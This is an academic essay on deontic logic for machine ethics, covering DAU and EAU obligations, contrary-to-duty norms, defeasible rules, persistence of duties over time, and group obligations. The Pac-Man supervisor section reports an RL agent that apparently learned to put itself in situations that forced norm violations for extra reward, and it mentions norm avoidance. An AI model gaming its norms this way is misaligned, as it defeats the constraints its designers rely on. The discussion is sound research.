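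That example is weaker than it looks, since DAU yields the same advice. Once the outcome worth 9 is unavailable, only those worth 7 and 8 remain, so the owner has an unconditional duty to have a white fence. But DAU no longer implies that the fence itself breaks a rule. If the owner built it last year, the tree still contains the earlier moment at which having no fence was both possible and obligatory, so a log of past duties would show the violation. If the fence was always unavoidable, the owner never had a duty to be without one.

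According to van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, "ought implies can" is appealing partly because it releases agents from impossible or excessive duties. Van Berkel distinguishes ten interpretations of the principle, so how much it releases them from is disputed. The principle makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it is less useful to an engineer. Under it, a car whose worn brakes cannot stop it at the line has no duty to stop there, but its manufacturer would want to know that the car falls short of the standard.

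### The missed visit

Prakken and Sergot's other case adds times to the obligations. On Monday you ought to help a friend on Tuesday. If you help, you ought not to apologise on Wednesday, and if you don't help, you ought to apologise then. In fact you won't help. Standard deontic logic then implies that you ought to help and also ought to apologise for not helping, as if an ideal week contained both. This result is known as the pragmatic oddity.

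Shea-Blymyer doesn't work this case through in DAU, but it is easy to do if Monday's choice fixes the whole plan:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Help, no apology | 10 |
| Help, apologise anyway | 8 |
| Don't help, apologise | 5 |
| Don't help, no apology | 2 |

On Monday you ought to help and not apologise. If you don't help, you ought to apologise, but this duty remains conditional as long as helping is possible. By Wednesday only the outcomes valued at 5 and 2 are left, so you have an unconditional duty to apologise and no longer a duty to help. You never have both duties at once, so the oddity does not arise. Shea-Blymyer notes that a rival logic, built on counterfactuals, solves this case but works less well for the fence example. This may be because it sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while DAU ranks them.

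A designer has to rank the bad outcomes as carefully as the good ones. Murakami's result that the values 0 and 1 are enough holds for a language without time or conditional duties, but van Berkel shows that it fails once the language describes time. In van Berkel's example, John and Paul each ought to try to work things out. If both try, each ought to thank the other afterwards, and if not, each ought to get help from friends. Suppose every complete history is worth either 0 or 1. For both to have the initial duty, either every history on which both try must be worth 1, or every history on which neither tries must be worth 0. Either way, there is a later moment from which all the futures are equally good. From then on neither of them has a duty that he could break, so either the duty to give thanks or the duty to get help is lost. All the duties in the example can hold together if the histories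 are given values from 1 to 4.

Pass-or-fail scoring is common in engineering, but it treats all failures as equally bad. If a designer scores every run of a car as 1 for no collision and 0 for a collision, then once a collision is unavoidable, every future is worth 0, and the car has no duty to brake to soften the impact.

### Equally good and incompatible actions

Suppose a lifeguard robot has one float and two people are drowning, one on the left and one on the right. Throwing the float to either person has utility 5, and keeping it has utility 0. Both throws are optimal, so the robot ought to throw the float left or right, but it has no duty to choose a particular side. A car choosing between two equally good parking spaces has duties of the same form.

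Many people would say that the robot faces a real moral dilemma, with a duty to each swimmer and no way to fulfil both. DAU cannot express this, but that does not make the robot's choice any harder. Either throw is acceptable and any tie-break will do, whereas two contradictory duties would imply every other duty as well. A designer can also choose values that reflect some of what the robot still owes the other swimmer. If the robot can radio for a boat to fetch that swimmer, then throwing and radioing is worth more than throwing alone, and radioing becomes a duty.

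The values cannot show that somebody went without help they were owed. The robot has fulfilled all its duties, so an investigator would find no violations in its log, just as in the parking example. The designer could keep a separate list of claims, such as "every swimmer in danger gets a float", and log each one that goes unmet, but that means writing down norms, which DAU was meant to avoid. The later work on EAU has not filled this gap either, since Makarova and Abbas set conflicts between norms aside for now.

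### Starting from norms

The main alternative takes norms as its input and derives duties from them. Defeasible deontic logic is the version that researchers have gone furthest in connecting to learning agents. "Defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. A small set of rules for a car might be:

- At a stop sign, the car ought to stop.
- If a police officer waves the car on, the rule above doesn't apply.
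- If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the car ought not to stop, and this rule outranks the rule about stop signs.

The police rule is a *defeater*, which blocks a duty without creating an opposite one, so it works as an explicit permission. The car has a duty to stop if some applicable rule supports that duty and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger rule in its favour. Other rules define what counts as what, for example that rolling over the line at walking pace counts as not stopping. Each conclusion has a proof that names the rules it uses, so an engineer can trace why the car had a duty and which exception removed it. In DAU, the corresponding explanation would be a comparison of numbers.

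The car's obligations don't depend on whether it can comply. If its brakes fail at a stop sign, it still ought to stop, and when it doesn't, the theorem prover registers a violation without any contradiction. Likewise, if a robot has separate rules for two swimmers and can follow only one, it has two duties and will violate one of them. Rules compete only when their conclusions directly contradict each other, such as "stop" and "don't stop". If neither rule outranks the other, no duty follows.

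Prakken and Sergot argued, as Shea-Blymyer reports, that defeat shouldn't be used to cancel duties an agent can't fulfil, because nobody could then tell whether the agent had violated the norm or had permission to ignore it. Shea-Blymyer also doubts that priorities resolve dilemmas, since DAU already ranks outcomes and any ranking can contain ties. That is fair, but when two named duties tie, there is at least still a record of both.

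### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested such a system on an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze eating food pellets, worth 10 points each, while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a "power" pellet, it can eat ghosts for a while, for 200 points each, but the researchers forbade eating them.

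Before every move, their normative supervisor translates the positions on the board into facts, passes these and the norms to a theorem prover, and removes every move that would break a norm. The agent then picks the remaining move that its learned policy rates highest. "Don't eat ghosts" is too abstract to filter moves, so the researchers also had to write rules such as "if an edible ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it".

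Over 1,000 games, an unsupervised agent ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game and won 90.9% of the time. With the supervisor, it ate 0.043 per game and won 90.7%. Its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, mostly because it rarely earned points for eating ghosts. The theorem prover took about a millisecond per move on a laptop.

The supervisor also logged the situations in which no move complied. In nearly all of them, Pac-Man was caught in a corridor or corner between two edible ghosts, and once it was stuck in a dead end. The researchers then proved that these are the only ways the game can force a violation. In an early run of a variant that prohibited eating only the blue ghost, they used the log and the game records to find another case, caused by a quirk of the game's timing. They added a rule against entering the dangerous squares, and the next 100 games had no violations. A longer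 run with a better-trained agent had none even without the new rule, so the rule's effect is uncertain, but the records clearly helped the engineers locate the problem. In DAU, a trapped Pac-Man would have no duty to spare the ghosts, so a log of violated duties would have been empty.

When no move complies, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it adds the assumption that Pac-Man ought to make that move, and computes

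$$\text{score} = \text{number of rules applied} - \text{number of rules defeated}$$

The researchers took the idea of choosing the option that conflicts with the fewest norms from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher. Counting broken norms is a crude way to compare harms. If going straight breaks one norm, against hitting pedestrians, and swerving breaks two minor ones, an agent following this method would hit the pedestrian. Ranking the norms doesn't help, because the ranking only settles direct contradictions between them. DAU's graded values would handle this choice better.

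Prakken and Sergot's objection also applies to the count. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the first paper on the system, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, equates defeated rules with violated ones, but the prover also classes a rule as defeated when a legitimate exception applies. This is harmless if the exception applies to every move, because it lowers all the scores equally, but it could make the count misleading if the exception applies only to some moves.

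The supervisor can handle contrary-to-duty norms. The researchers added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so standing still. This rule has the same structure as the white fence example. They then replayed one logged position where every move risked eating a ghost. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only staying put, since moving east or west would have broken both norms. The demonstration covers only a single position, but the logic is general.

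Exceptions were more troublesome. In one version, Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely once it had broken the ban on eating them. It violated the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Under the plain ban it had eaten only 43, so it violated the norm at most 43 times. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards after a first violation taught the agent to get into situations where it would be forced to commit one. This is plausible, but chance alone would often produce a gap of this size. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a related problem, norm avoidance, in which an agent gets around its norms by making them inapplicable.

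### Looking ahead

A supervisor that filters one move at a time cannot plan. With the squares that hold the power pellets also banned, the agent could still win in principle, but it won only 13.9% of its games. Its policy kept choosing moves that the supervisor blocked, and it often stood still until a ghost caught it.

One remedy is to use the norms during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) uses the theorem prover to determine when to punish the learner, so that the policy itself comes to avoid violations. Neufeld (2023) tested both approaches in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and concluded that each is effective but flawed and that they work best together.

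Engineers could also compile the norms into temporal logic and use existing safety tools. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) presents an algorithm that checks every combination of facts about a state and bans those that violate a norm. The algorithm handles exceptions and priorities, but the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. It has trouble with contrary-to-duty norms, because a description of the paths that break no rule doesn't specify what an agent should do once it has broken one.

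Later methods attach a penalty to each kind of violation. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) applies this approach to contrary-to-duty norms and exceptions. The method penalises violations and doesn't reward compliance, because an agent also complies with a norm whenever the norm isn't in force. For example, a car that earned a point for every second without running a stop sign could get a high score by staying parked.

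The penalties also have to reflect which norms matter more. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) found a strict ranking of norms unsuitable for risky environments. Under such a ranking, an agent whose actions can slightly raise the chance of violating the top norm ignores all the other norms and its task. Their method lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one, and searches for penalties that produce this behaviour. But someone then has to decide how much improvement on one norm justifies a given loss on another, which is the kind of judgement DAU requires at the start.

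### Learning the norms by watching

All of these systems need someone to supply the norms. Alcaraz notes that engineers often have to write them by hand, and that finding the exceptions, and the exceptions to those exceptions, can be even harder. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little proposed learning norms from demonstrations by agents that already follow them.

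The learner records what the demonstrators do in each state. If they always take the same action in a state, it marks that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it marks all of those as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden. It then learns its task by trial and error, but only has to experiment in states where it has more than one permitted action.

The learner was tested in a simulated supermarket, where it had to fetch a basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, it found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had to choose an action. It succeeded nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. By comparing two complete shopping trips, a second algorithm extracted the more general duties of getting a basket, picking up items, paying, and leaving.

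The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the demonstrations came from an agent that had already trained for 2,500 attempts. That agent had learned to behave from penalties triggered by hand-written norm monitors, so people had still supplied the norms. Human demonstrators would remove this step, but the learner still could not distinguish a norm from a habit. There is no social rule about which way to walk on 278 squares of a supermarket floor, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one. This hardly matters for fetching a basket, but it would if the machine had to explain itself or decide which rule to break in an emergency.

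The method also assumes that every action has its intended effect. If the robot slips into a state that no demonstrator visited, it treats the state as forbidden and has not learned how to leave it. Demonstrators who never break a rule cannot show what to do after breaking one, so contrary-to-duty norms are the norms this learner is least likely to acquire. Scheutz and Little suggest falling back on the more general duties, such as paying before leaving. A value function could also help by ranking the ways out of a situation that nobody has demonstrated.

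## Obligations over time

DAU recomputes an agent's duties at every moment from the histories still open. An engineer needs to know which duties will carry over, since a robot that ought to deliver medicine by noon should still be working on it at eleven. In 2021, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas looked for general rules for this and found that two plausible ones fail.

### Two rules that fail

Suppose a car on a motorway is approaching its junction. At moment *m*1 it can move into the exit lane or stay in its lane. If it stays, it reaches moment *m*2, where it can cut across the traffic into the exit or drive on to the next junction.

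| History | What the car does | Leaves at its junction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*1 | Moves over, then exits | Yes | 10 |
| *h*2 | Stays, then cuts across | Yes | 3 |
| *h*3 | Stays, then drives on | No | 7 |

Moving over dominates staying, so at *m*1 the car ought to move over and ought to leave at its junction.

One would expect that if an agent ought to ensure that φ holds next, then at the next moment it ought to ensure φ. With *X* for "next", this is

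$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon X\varphi] \rightarrow X\,\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \varphi]$$

Let φ be "the car is in the exit lane". At *m*1 the car ought to ensure that φ holds next. If it stays in its current lane, φ is false at *m*2 on every history. The car cannot change that at *m*2, and ought implies can, so it has no obligation at *m*2 to make φ true at that moment.

The obvious repair is to require that the agent can still do what it ought to have done. If it ought to ensure that φ eventually holds, does not ensure this now, and will still be able to at the next moment, then it should still have the duty. With ◇ for "eventually" and ∃ for "on some history", this is

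$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \Diamond\varphi] \wedge \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \Diamond\varphi] \wedge X\,\exists[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \Diamond\varphi] \rightarrow X\,\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \Diamond\varphi]$$

Now let φ be "the car leaves at its junction". If the car stays in its lane at *m*1, all three conditions hold, because it can still leave there by cutting across. But at *m*2, driving on is worth 7 and cutting across is worth only 3, so the car now has a duty to miss its junction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas refuted both rules with small trees like this one.

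DAU gives the right answer here, because a driver who has missed the exit lane should drive on. In a logic where the duty always persisted, the car would be obliged to swerve. Other duties should persist. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today. That person ought to go tomorrow, and DAU gives this result if a visit today is worth 10, a visit tomorrow 6 and no visit 0. The two cases differ only in their values, so a rule that mentions only duties, abilities and times cannot give the right answer in both.

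Broersen and Brunel (2008), in *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, by contrast, looked for a logic in which unfulfilled duties about the future carry over. In an earlier version of that work, they found that such duties persist from any state in which the agent violates no duty about the present. After a violation, the logic switches to a lower standard of what counts as ideal. So even in this logic, a car that fails to move over when it should may lose its duty to exit.

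### Acting optimally

In both counterexamples the car takes an action that is not optimal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas exclude such cases with $a^*$, their symbol for taking an optimal action. With ∀ for "on every history", they proved three rules:

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon X\varphi] \wedge a^* \rightarrow X\,\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \varphi]$$

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \Diamond\varphi] \wedge a^* \wedge \forall\neg\varphi \rightarrow X\,\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \Diamond\varphi]$$

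$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \varphi \vee X\psi] \wedge [\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \neg\varphi] \wedge a^* \rightarrow X\,\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \psi]$$

The condition $\forall\neg\varphi$ is included because an agent that has just fulfilled a duty need not still have it. The rule with ψ applies when an agent ought to do one thing now or another next, and the agent rules out the first.

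These rules are valid, but they establish much less than they seem to. If the agent ought to ensure that φ holds next, and takes an optimal action, then φ holds next on every history in that action. All the histories through the next moment lie inside that action, so when that moment comes, φ is true on every remaining history, whatever the agent does. DAU counts anything settled as obligatory, so the duty survives only in the sense in which a car that cannot stop on sheet ice ought to run the stop sign. The same reasoning applies to the other two rules. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's proof of the rule for "next" omits the step that all histories through the next moment lie inside the chosen action, and shows only that φ comes true on the history the agent actually follows. They use this step in a later proof, and it closes the gap.

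Van Berkel calls an obligation deliberative only if what it requires might still fail to happen. If "ought" has this meaning in the three conclusions, each is false whenever its premises are true. An engineer therefore cannot use these rules to find out what a machine still has to do.

The rule with ψ doesn't apply to someone who stays at home today if there is a duty to ensure a visit to the ill relative today or tomorrow, although it seems to fit the case, with φ as a visit today and ψ as a visit tomorrow. Staying at home today cannot be optimal under that duty, because the person can also stay at home tomorrow, so a visit on one of the two days is not guaranteed.

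Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have one rule that does cover such a person:

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \varphi \vee X\psi] \wedge [\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \neg\varphi] \wedge X\,\exists[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \psi] \rightarrow X\,\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}\colon \psi]$$

It doesn't require optimal action, but it holds only in models that meet a condition. Whenever an action rules out φ and leads to a moment at which the agent can ensure ψ, every optimal action at that moment must ensure ψ. In the case of the relative, visiting tomorrow must be the best action once today's visit has been missed, which is almost the conclusion itself. An engineer who checks the condition has to work out the optimal actions at the later moments, and those already determine the duties there. The condition is more useful as advice on choosing values. If a machine should make up for missed duties,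 doing so has to score higher than anything else it could do at that point.

Advice of this kind makes sense because each history in DAU keeps its value as time passes. No fixed assignment of 0 and 1 can represent Van Berkel's example of John and Paul, but those two numbers are enough if they can be reassigned at every moment. With reassignment, though, nothing connects the values at one moment with those at the next, so a history could count as a failure in the morning and a success in the afternoon.

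### From single choices to strategies

A robot carrying medicine down a corridor can turn back at any step. Only the last step guarantees delivery, because each earlier step leaves open histories on which the robot later turns back. Since ought implies can, the robot has no duty to deliver the medicine until it has almost done so, and the same is true of most long tasks.

*Strategic Oughts* (Horty, 2001) deals with this by evaluating strategies. A strategy is a function that picks an available action at each moment, much as a policy picks one in each state. A strategy guarantees A if A is true on every history that can result from following it. The agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A when every optimal strategy guarantees A. The strategy "keep walking, then hand over the medicine" guarantees delivery, so if it is the best one, the robot has an obligation from its first step onwards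 to deliver the medicine.

Horty also lets the modeller limit how far ahead a strategy reaches by specifying a "field of concern". Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, points out that if the field contains only the present moment, strategic obligations are the same as ordinary ones, and that Horty doesn't say which field is right for a given problem. McNamara, in *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, calls the whole treatment a "thumbnail sketch".

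Strategies do not solve the problem of overlapping outcomes: a possible motor failure in every strategy removes the robot's duties just as the tyre burst removed the car's. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* avoids this by ranking actions by expected value. A strategy π is optimal there if it takes only optimal actions at every moment. Write $h \in \pi(m')$ when *h* belongs to an action that π allows at *m′*. The histories that π leaves open from *m* are

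$$H_{m,\pi} = \{h \in H_m : h \in \pi(m')\ \text{for every moment } m' \text{ on } h \text{ from } m \text{ onwards}\}$$

where $H_m$ is the set of all histories through *m*. The expected strategic obligation is then

$$m/h \models \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}\colon A] \quad\text{iff}\quad H_{m,\pi} \subseteq |A|_m\ \text{ for every optimal } \pi$$

The published definition leaves out the words "on *h*". Without them, a history would also have to pass through moments on other branches, so some strategies would have no histories and would guarantee everything, including contradictions. Software should use the version above.

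In the paper's example, an agent chooses between an action with an expected value of 7.5 and an action that leads to a second choice. There, the agent can ensure A, for a value of 10, or do something else with an expected value of 6.8. The only optimal strategy ensures A, so the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A. It has no ordinary obligation to do so, because its first action leaves the second choice open.

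### Professor Procrastinate

A strategic obligation tells the agent to start on the best plan, whether or not it will finish. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, usually with a case that Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) discusses a version in which a professor is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. It would be best to accept and write the review. But after accepting, the professor would keep putting it off, and nobody would review the book, which is the worst result. Let accepting and writing be worth 10, accepting and not writing 0, and declining 5.

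These are the numbers from Horty's gambling problem, and DAU gives the same result. Neither action dominates, so the professor has no duty either way. DAU treats the professor's own later choice like the toss of a coin. Nair discusses a similar case, about an invitation to a former partner's wedding, and finds the even odder consequence that the person invited has no duty to avoid accepting and then behaving badly. Likewise, the professor has no duty to avoid accepting and then not writing, since accepting is optimal and still allows not writing. Actualists and possibilists, the two main camps in the dispute, would both reject this.

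Under EAU, the professor ought to accept. An action's expected value is calculated as if the agent will make the best choices afterwards, so accepting is worth the full 10. But an ordinary EAU obligation covers only what the present action guarantees, and accepting does not guarantee a review, so the professor does not yet have a duty to write one. The strategic version adds that duty, because the only optimal strategy is to accept and write. Under either version, a professor who accepts and then, as predicted, does not write the review ends up with 0.

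### Actualists and possibilists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the dispute. Possibilists hold that you ought to do something if it is part of the best series of acts you can perform over the rest of your life, so they conclude that the professor ought to accept. Actualists compare what would happen after each option, so they conclude that the professor ought to decline. Both sides can agree that the professor is able to write the review, but they disagree about whether it matters that the professor wouldn't write it.

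The main objection to possibilism is that following it can produce the worst outcome. Possibilists hold that the professor should accept even if somebody would die because the professor accepted and then did nothing. They reply that the professor also has a conditional duty to decline if no review will follow. DAU implies this duty, because among the histories on which the professor writes no review, declining is worth 5 and accepting 0. But the duty stays conditional as long as the professor can still write the review, and the professor has to answer the invitation now.

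A friend who knew the professor's habits would surely advise declining, which seems to support actualism. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answers that the best advice is not always true. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, you should say "turn left".

Actualism has the opposite fault of excusing people from duties because of their own bad character. The professor, for example, escapes a duty just by being lazy. Actualism can even require wrongdoing. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he ought to kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

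Jackson and Pargetter soften this by making duties depend on the options being compared. The professor ought to accept and write when the options are complete plans, but ought to decline when they are immediate replies. Nobody can do both, but a professor who accepted and wrote would violate neither duty, because it would then be false that accepting leads to no review. This position is incompatible with DAU and EAU, in which obligations are closed under consequence, so if the professor ought to accept and write, the professor ought to accept. Nair concludes that Horty's theory has no obvious way to accommodate actualism. Horty suggested expressing the actualist claim as the conditional duty to decline, but Nair notes that possibilists accept that duty too.

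Smith, and later Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross, proposed a compromise based on what the agent can control now. If forming a firm intention today to accept and write would result in the professor writing the review, the professor ought to accept, and laziness is no excuse. If it wouldn't, the later failure is like a fact about somebody else, and the professor ought to decline. Nair suggests using this test to choose Horty's field of concern, which would then contain exactly the choices the agent now controls. However, when writing falls outside the field, Horty's logic again compares {10, 0} with 5, so it only permits the professor to decline, whereas the compromise requires it. Critics object that the compromise still excuses agents whose faults are so deep that no present intention can overcome them.

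All this assumes there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* develops a middle position for people who think free choice requires an open future. If the professor has a chance *p* of writing the review after accepting, then accepting is worth 10*p* on average, which is better than declining when *p* is above one half.

### Machines with predictable faults

For a machine, developers can often measure *p* by running the trained policy through thousands of simulated journeys and counting how often it finishes what it starts. Suppose overtaking a lorry is worth 10 if a car completes the manoeuvre and 0 if it hesitates halfway, while staying behind is worth 5. In tests, the car hesitates four times out of five. EAU assumes that the car will make the best later choices, which implies that it ought to overtake. But with the policy the car actually has, overtaking has an expected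 value of 2, so it should stay behind.

A simple repair would be for a version of EAU to use an action's value under the agent's current policy instead of its value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Reinforcement learning already distinguishes the two. This change would give actualism a place in the logic. The professor would have a single duty, to decline, as in an early actualist theory of Smith's that judges the first choice by what would follow it. Obligations would still be closed under consequence, since they would still come from a set of best actions.

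But a manufacturer that judged its cars only by these duties would miss some faults. A car that always hesitated would have no duty to overtake properly, so a test for violated duties would find nothing wrong. The control test suggests using both versions. While developers can still retrain the policy, they control its later behaviour and should check it against the duties that assume good choices throughout. Once the car is on the road with a fixed policy, it has to plan around its own hesitation. Even then, the example of the murderer is a reason to keep some prohibitions absolute. Otherwise, a car that expected to run three red lights could have a duty to run one now, if that would make it pull over for repairs.

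Another of Smith's cases shows that a car should never treat its other actions at the same moment as fixed when deciding what to do. A driver in a tunnel is behind a slow truck. The best option is to stay in lane without accelerating, but the driver is about to change lanes without accelerating. Given the lane change, it would be better to accelerate, because that disrupts traffic less, and given that the driver won't accelerate, it would be better to stay in lane. A driver who follows both pieces of advice accelerates into the back of the truck.

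DAU and EAU avoid this mistake as long as each action covers everything the car does at that moment, including steering and speed. A designer who models the steering and speed controllers as separate agents loses that protection. In DAU, whether changing lanes is better than staying then depends on what the speed controller does, and whether accelerating is better depends on the steering. Neither controller has a dominant action, so DAU permits both of the choices that together make the car hit the truck.

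## Other agents and group obligations

The steering and speed controllers in the tunnel belong to the same car, so its designer can merge them into one agent. A designer cannot merge two robots that belong to different companies, and so has to rely on DAU's assumptions that agents choose independently and that each history has the same value for every agent.

### Two buttons

Allan Gibbard described a case in 1965 that Donald Regan later made famous. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and decide at the same moment whether to push it.

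| | Poof pushes | Poof refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff refrains | 0 | 6 |

Whiff and Poof's interests don't conflict, since 10 is the best outcome for both. If Poof pushes, pushing is worth 10 to Whiff and refraining is worth 0. If Poof refrains, pushing is worth 0 and refraining is worth 6. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal, and Whiff has no duty to push and no duty to refrain. The same is true of Poof. Each agent compares its actions separately for each choice the other could make, so neither compares the 10 with the 6.

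Horty, in *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* (2011), extends the definitions from single agents to a group Γ. A group action combines one action from each member, and the cases are the combined choices of everybody outside the group:

$$\mathit{State}^m_\Gamma = \mathit{Choice}^m_{\mathit{Agent}-\Gamma}$$

Dominance and optimality then work as before. If Whiff and Poof are the only agents, nobody is outside the group, so there is only one case and all four combinations are compared directly. The combination worth 10 dominates the rest, so the pair ought to see to it that both push. The pair therefore ought to see to it that Whiff pushes, although Whiff has no such duty. McNamara mentions the general question of whether a member ought to play its part if the group can do what it ought to do only when that member does so. In DAU, the member's obligation does not follow from the group's.

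A designer who tests each machine against its own duties therefore learns nothing about how well the pair will do. If Whiff pushes and Poof refrains, each takes an optimal action and the tests find no violation, but the outcome is worth 0. Horty points out that this combination isn't even an equilibrium, because either agent could have improved the result by switching alone.

The group's duty also leaves open how its members are to coordinate. The pair counts as able to produce the outcome with value 10 simply because some combination of their actions produces it.

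A designer who controls both machines can program both to push. More generally, assigning each machine a part in a best group plan need not conflict with its individual duties. Bartha highlights a related result in Horty's book, that suitably defined versions of act and rule utilitarianism can always agree on at least one right action, provided each theory has one. When the agents have finitely many actions, the designer can start from a best group action and go through the members one at a time, replacing any dominated part with an undominated action that dominates it. Each replacement leaves the group at least as well off, because every agent assigns the same value to a given outcome. The designer ends up with a best group action in which every machine also acts optimally.

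If the designer controls only Whiff, DAU provides no guidance. Letting Poof go first only partly helps. Once Poof has pushed, Whiff ought to push, because that yields 10 rather than 0. But Poof still has no duty to push, because pushing could lead to 10 or 0, not pushing could lead to 0 or 6, and DAU doesn't assume that Whiff will do its duty afterwards.

The designer could also lower the value from 6 to 0 for the outcome where both machines refrain. Pushing is then better if the other machine pushes and no worse if it doesn't, so each machine ought to push. But if Poof's button is jammed, Whiff has no duty either way, because every remaining outcome is worth 0. Under the original values, Whiff would have a duty to refrain, which would secure the outcome worth 6.

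### Judging an action afterwards

Gibbard judged each agent's action by what the other agent actually did. Jordan Howard Sobel defended this in 1968, arguing that act utilitarianism cannot be used to judge an action without assumptions about what other agents do. Suppose Whiff and Poof both refrain from pushing. Given that Poof refrained, Whiff would have reduced the value from 6 to 0 by pushing, so Whiff acted rightly. By the same reasoning, so did Poof. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* uses the case to show that everybody can follow act utilitarianism and still end up in a bad equilibrium.

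Horty calls this the orthodox view and combines it with the dominance view in a single theory. An action *K*, performed at *m*, is right or wrong from the standpoint of some moment *m′*:

$$K \text{ is right at } m \text{ from } m' \quad\text{iff}\quad K \in \mathit{Optimal}^m_\alpha/\mathit{State}^m_\alpha(H_{m'})$$

Here $\mathit{State}^m_\alpha(H_{m'})$ keeps only the cases that are consistent with at least one history through *m′*. From *m* or any earlier moment, every case is still open, so the verdict is the same as in DAU. From a later moment, only the case that the other agents chose remains, and the verdict is the orthodox one. The definition fixes what the others did but keeps the agent's own alternatives in the comparison. If it also fixed the agent's own action, that action would be the only one left, and every action would be right in hindsight.

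A group may act wrongly even if every member acts rightly, whether actions are judged at the moment of choice or from a later standpoint. At the moment of choice, Whiff and Poof can both act rightly and produce 0. From a later standpoint, right actions by every member always form an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be the one worth 6.

Regan and Frank Jackson both held that when a group acts rightly, so does each member. Horty shows that this is correct when the actions are judged afterward, but not when they are judged at the moment of choice. Suppose a tank will overflow unless at least one of two robots closes a valve. A dry floor is worth 1 and a flood 0. If the first robot leaves the valve open and the second closes it, the pair has achieved the best outcome. But at the moment of choice the first robot acts wrongly, because closing the valve would guarantee a dry floor and leaving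 it open doesn't. Once the floor has stayed dry, the same action counts as right.

Shea-Blymyer describes the theory as one about groups with knowledge of future moments, and concludes that it shows how important information is to a group's success. This reading is loose, because Horty's definition does not refer to what anyone knows. A robot that has to choose at *m* also cannot adopt a later standpoint it hasn't reached. The later standpoint is useful for reviewing a decision, but it can be too lenient even then. An investigator who used it would clear the robot that left the valve open, even though that robot relied on the other one without any guarantee.

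### When the agents want different things

Whiff and Poof share a value, so they only have to coordinate. Bartha finds that models with a shared value leave out conflicts such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. *Contrary-To-Duties in Games* (Turrini, Parent and colleagues, 2012) gives each player its own preferences and describes a game with this structure.

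Player *i* has two left shoes and player *j* has two right shoes. They decide simultaneously, without negotiating, whether to give the other player zero, one or two shoes. A player gets one point for each shoe it ends up with and an extra point for each matching pair. The table shows *i*'s points first, then *j*'s.

| | *j* gives none | *j* gives one | *j* gives two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* gives none | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 6, 0 |
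| *i* gives one | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| *i* gives two | 0, 6 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If *i* gives no shoes, it earns 2, 4 or 6 points, depending on what *j* does. Giving one earns 1, 3 or 4, and giving two earns 0, 1 or 2. Giving none therefore dominates for *i* and, by symmetry, for *j*. Each player ought to keep both shoes, and each ends up with 2 points, although each would have had 3 if both had given one. To work out its duty, a player needs to know only what the other can do, not what the other wants.

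Pure altruism works no better. If each player ranks its actions by the other's points, giving both shoes dominates, so the players swap their entire collections and again have 2 points each.

Turrini and colleagues suggest using contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when an agent breaks its main duty. A selfish player that gives something ought to give one shoe, and so ought an altruist that doesn't give both. If both players follow these obligations instead of their main duties, each gets 3 points.

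This describes the good outcome but gives the players no reason to choose it. A selfish player has the second-best duty only if it breaks the main one, which the logic still forbids. Even if *i* were certain that *j* would give one shoe, *i* would do better by keeping both (4 points) than by giving one (3 points).

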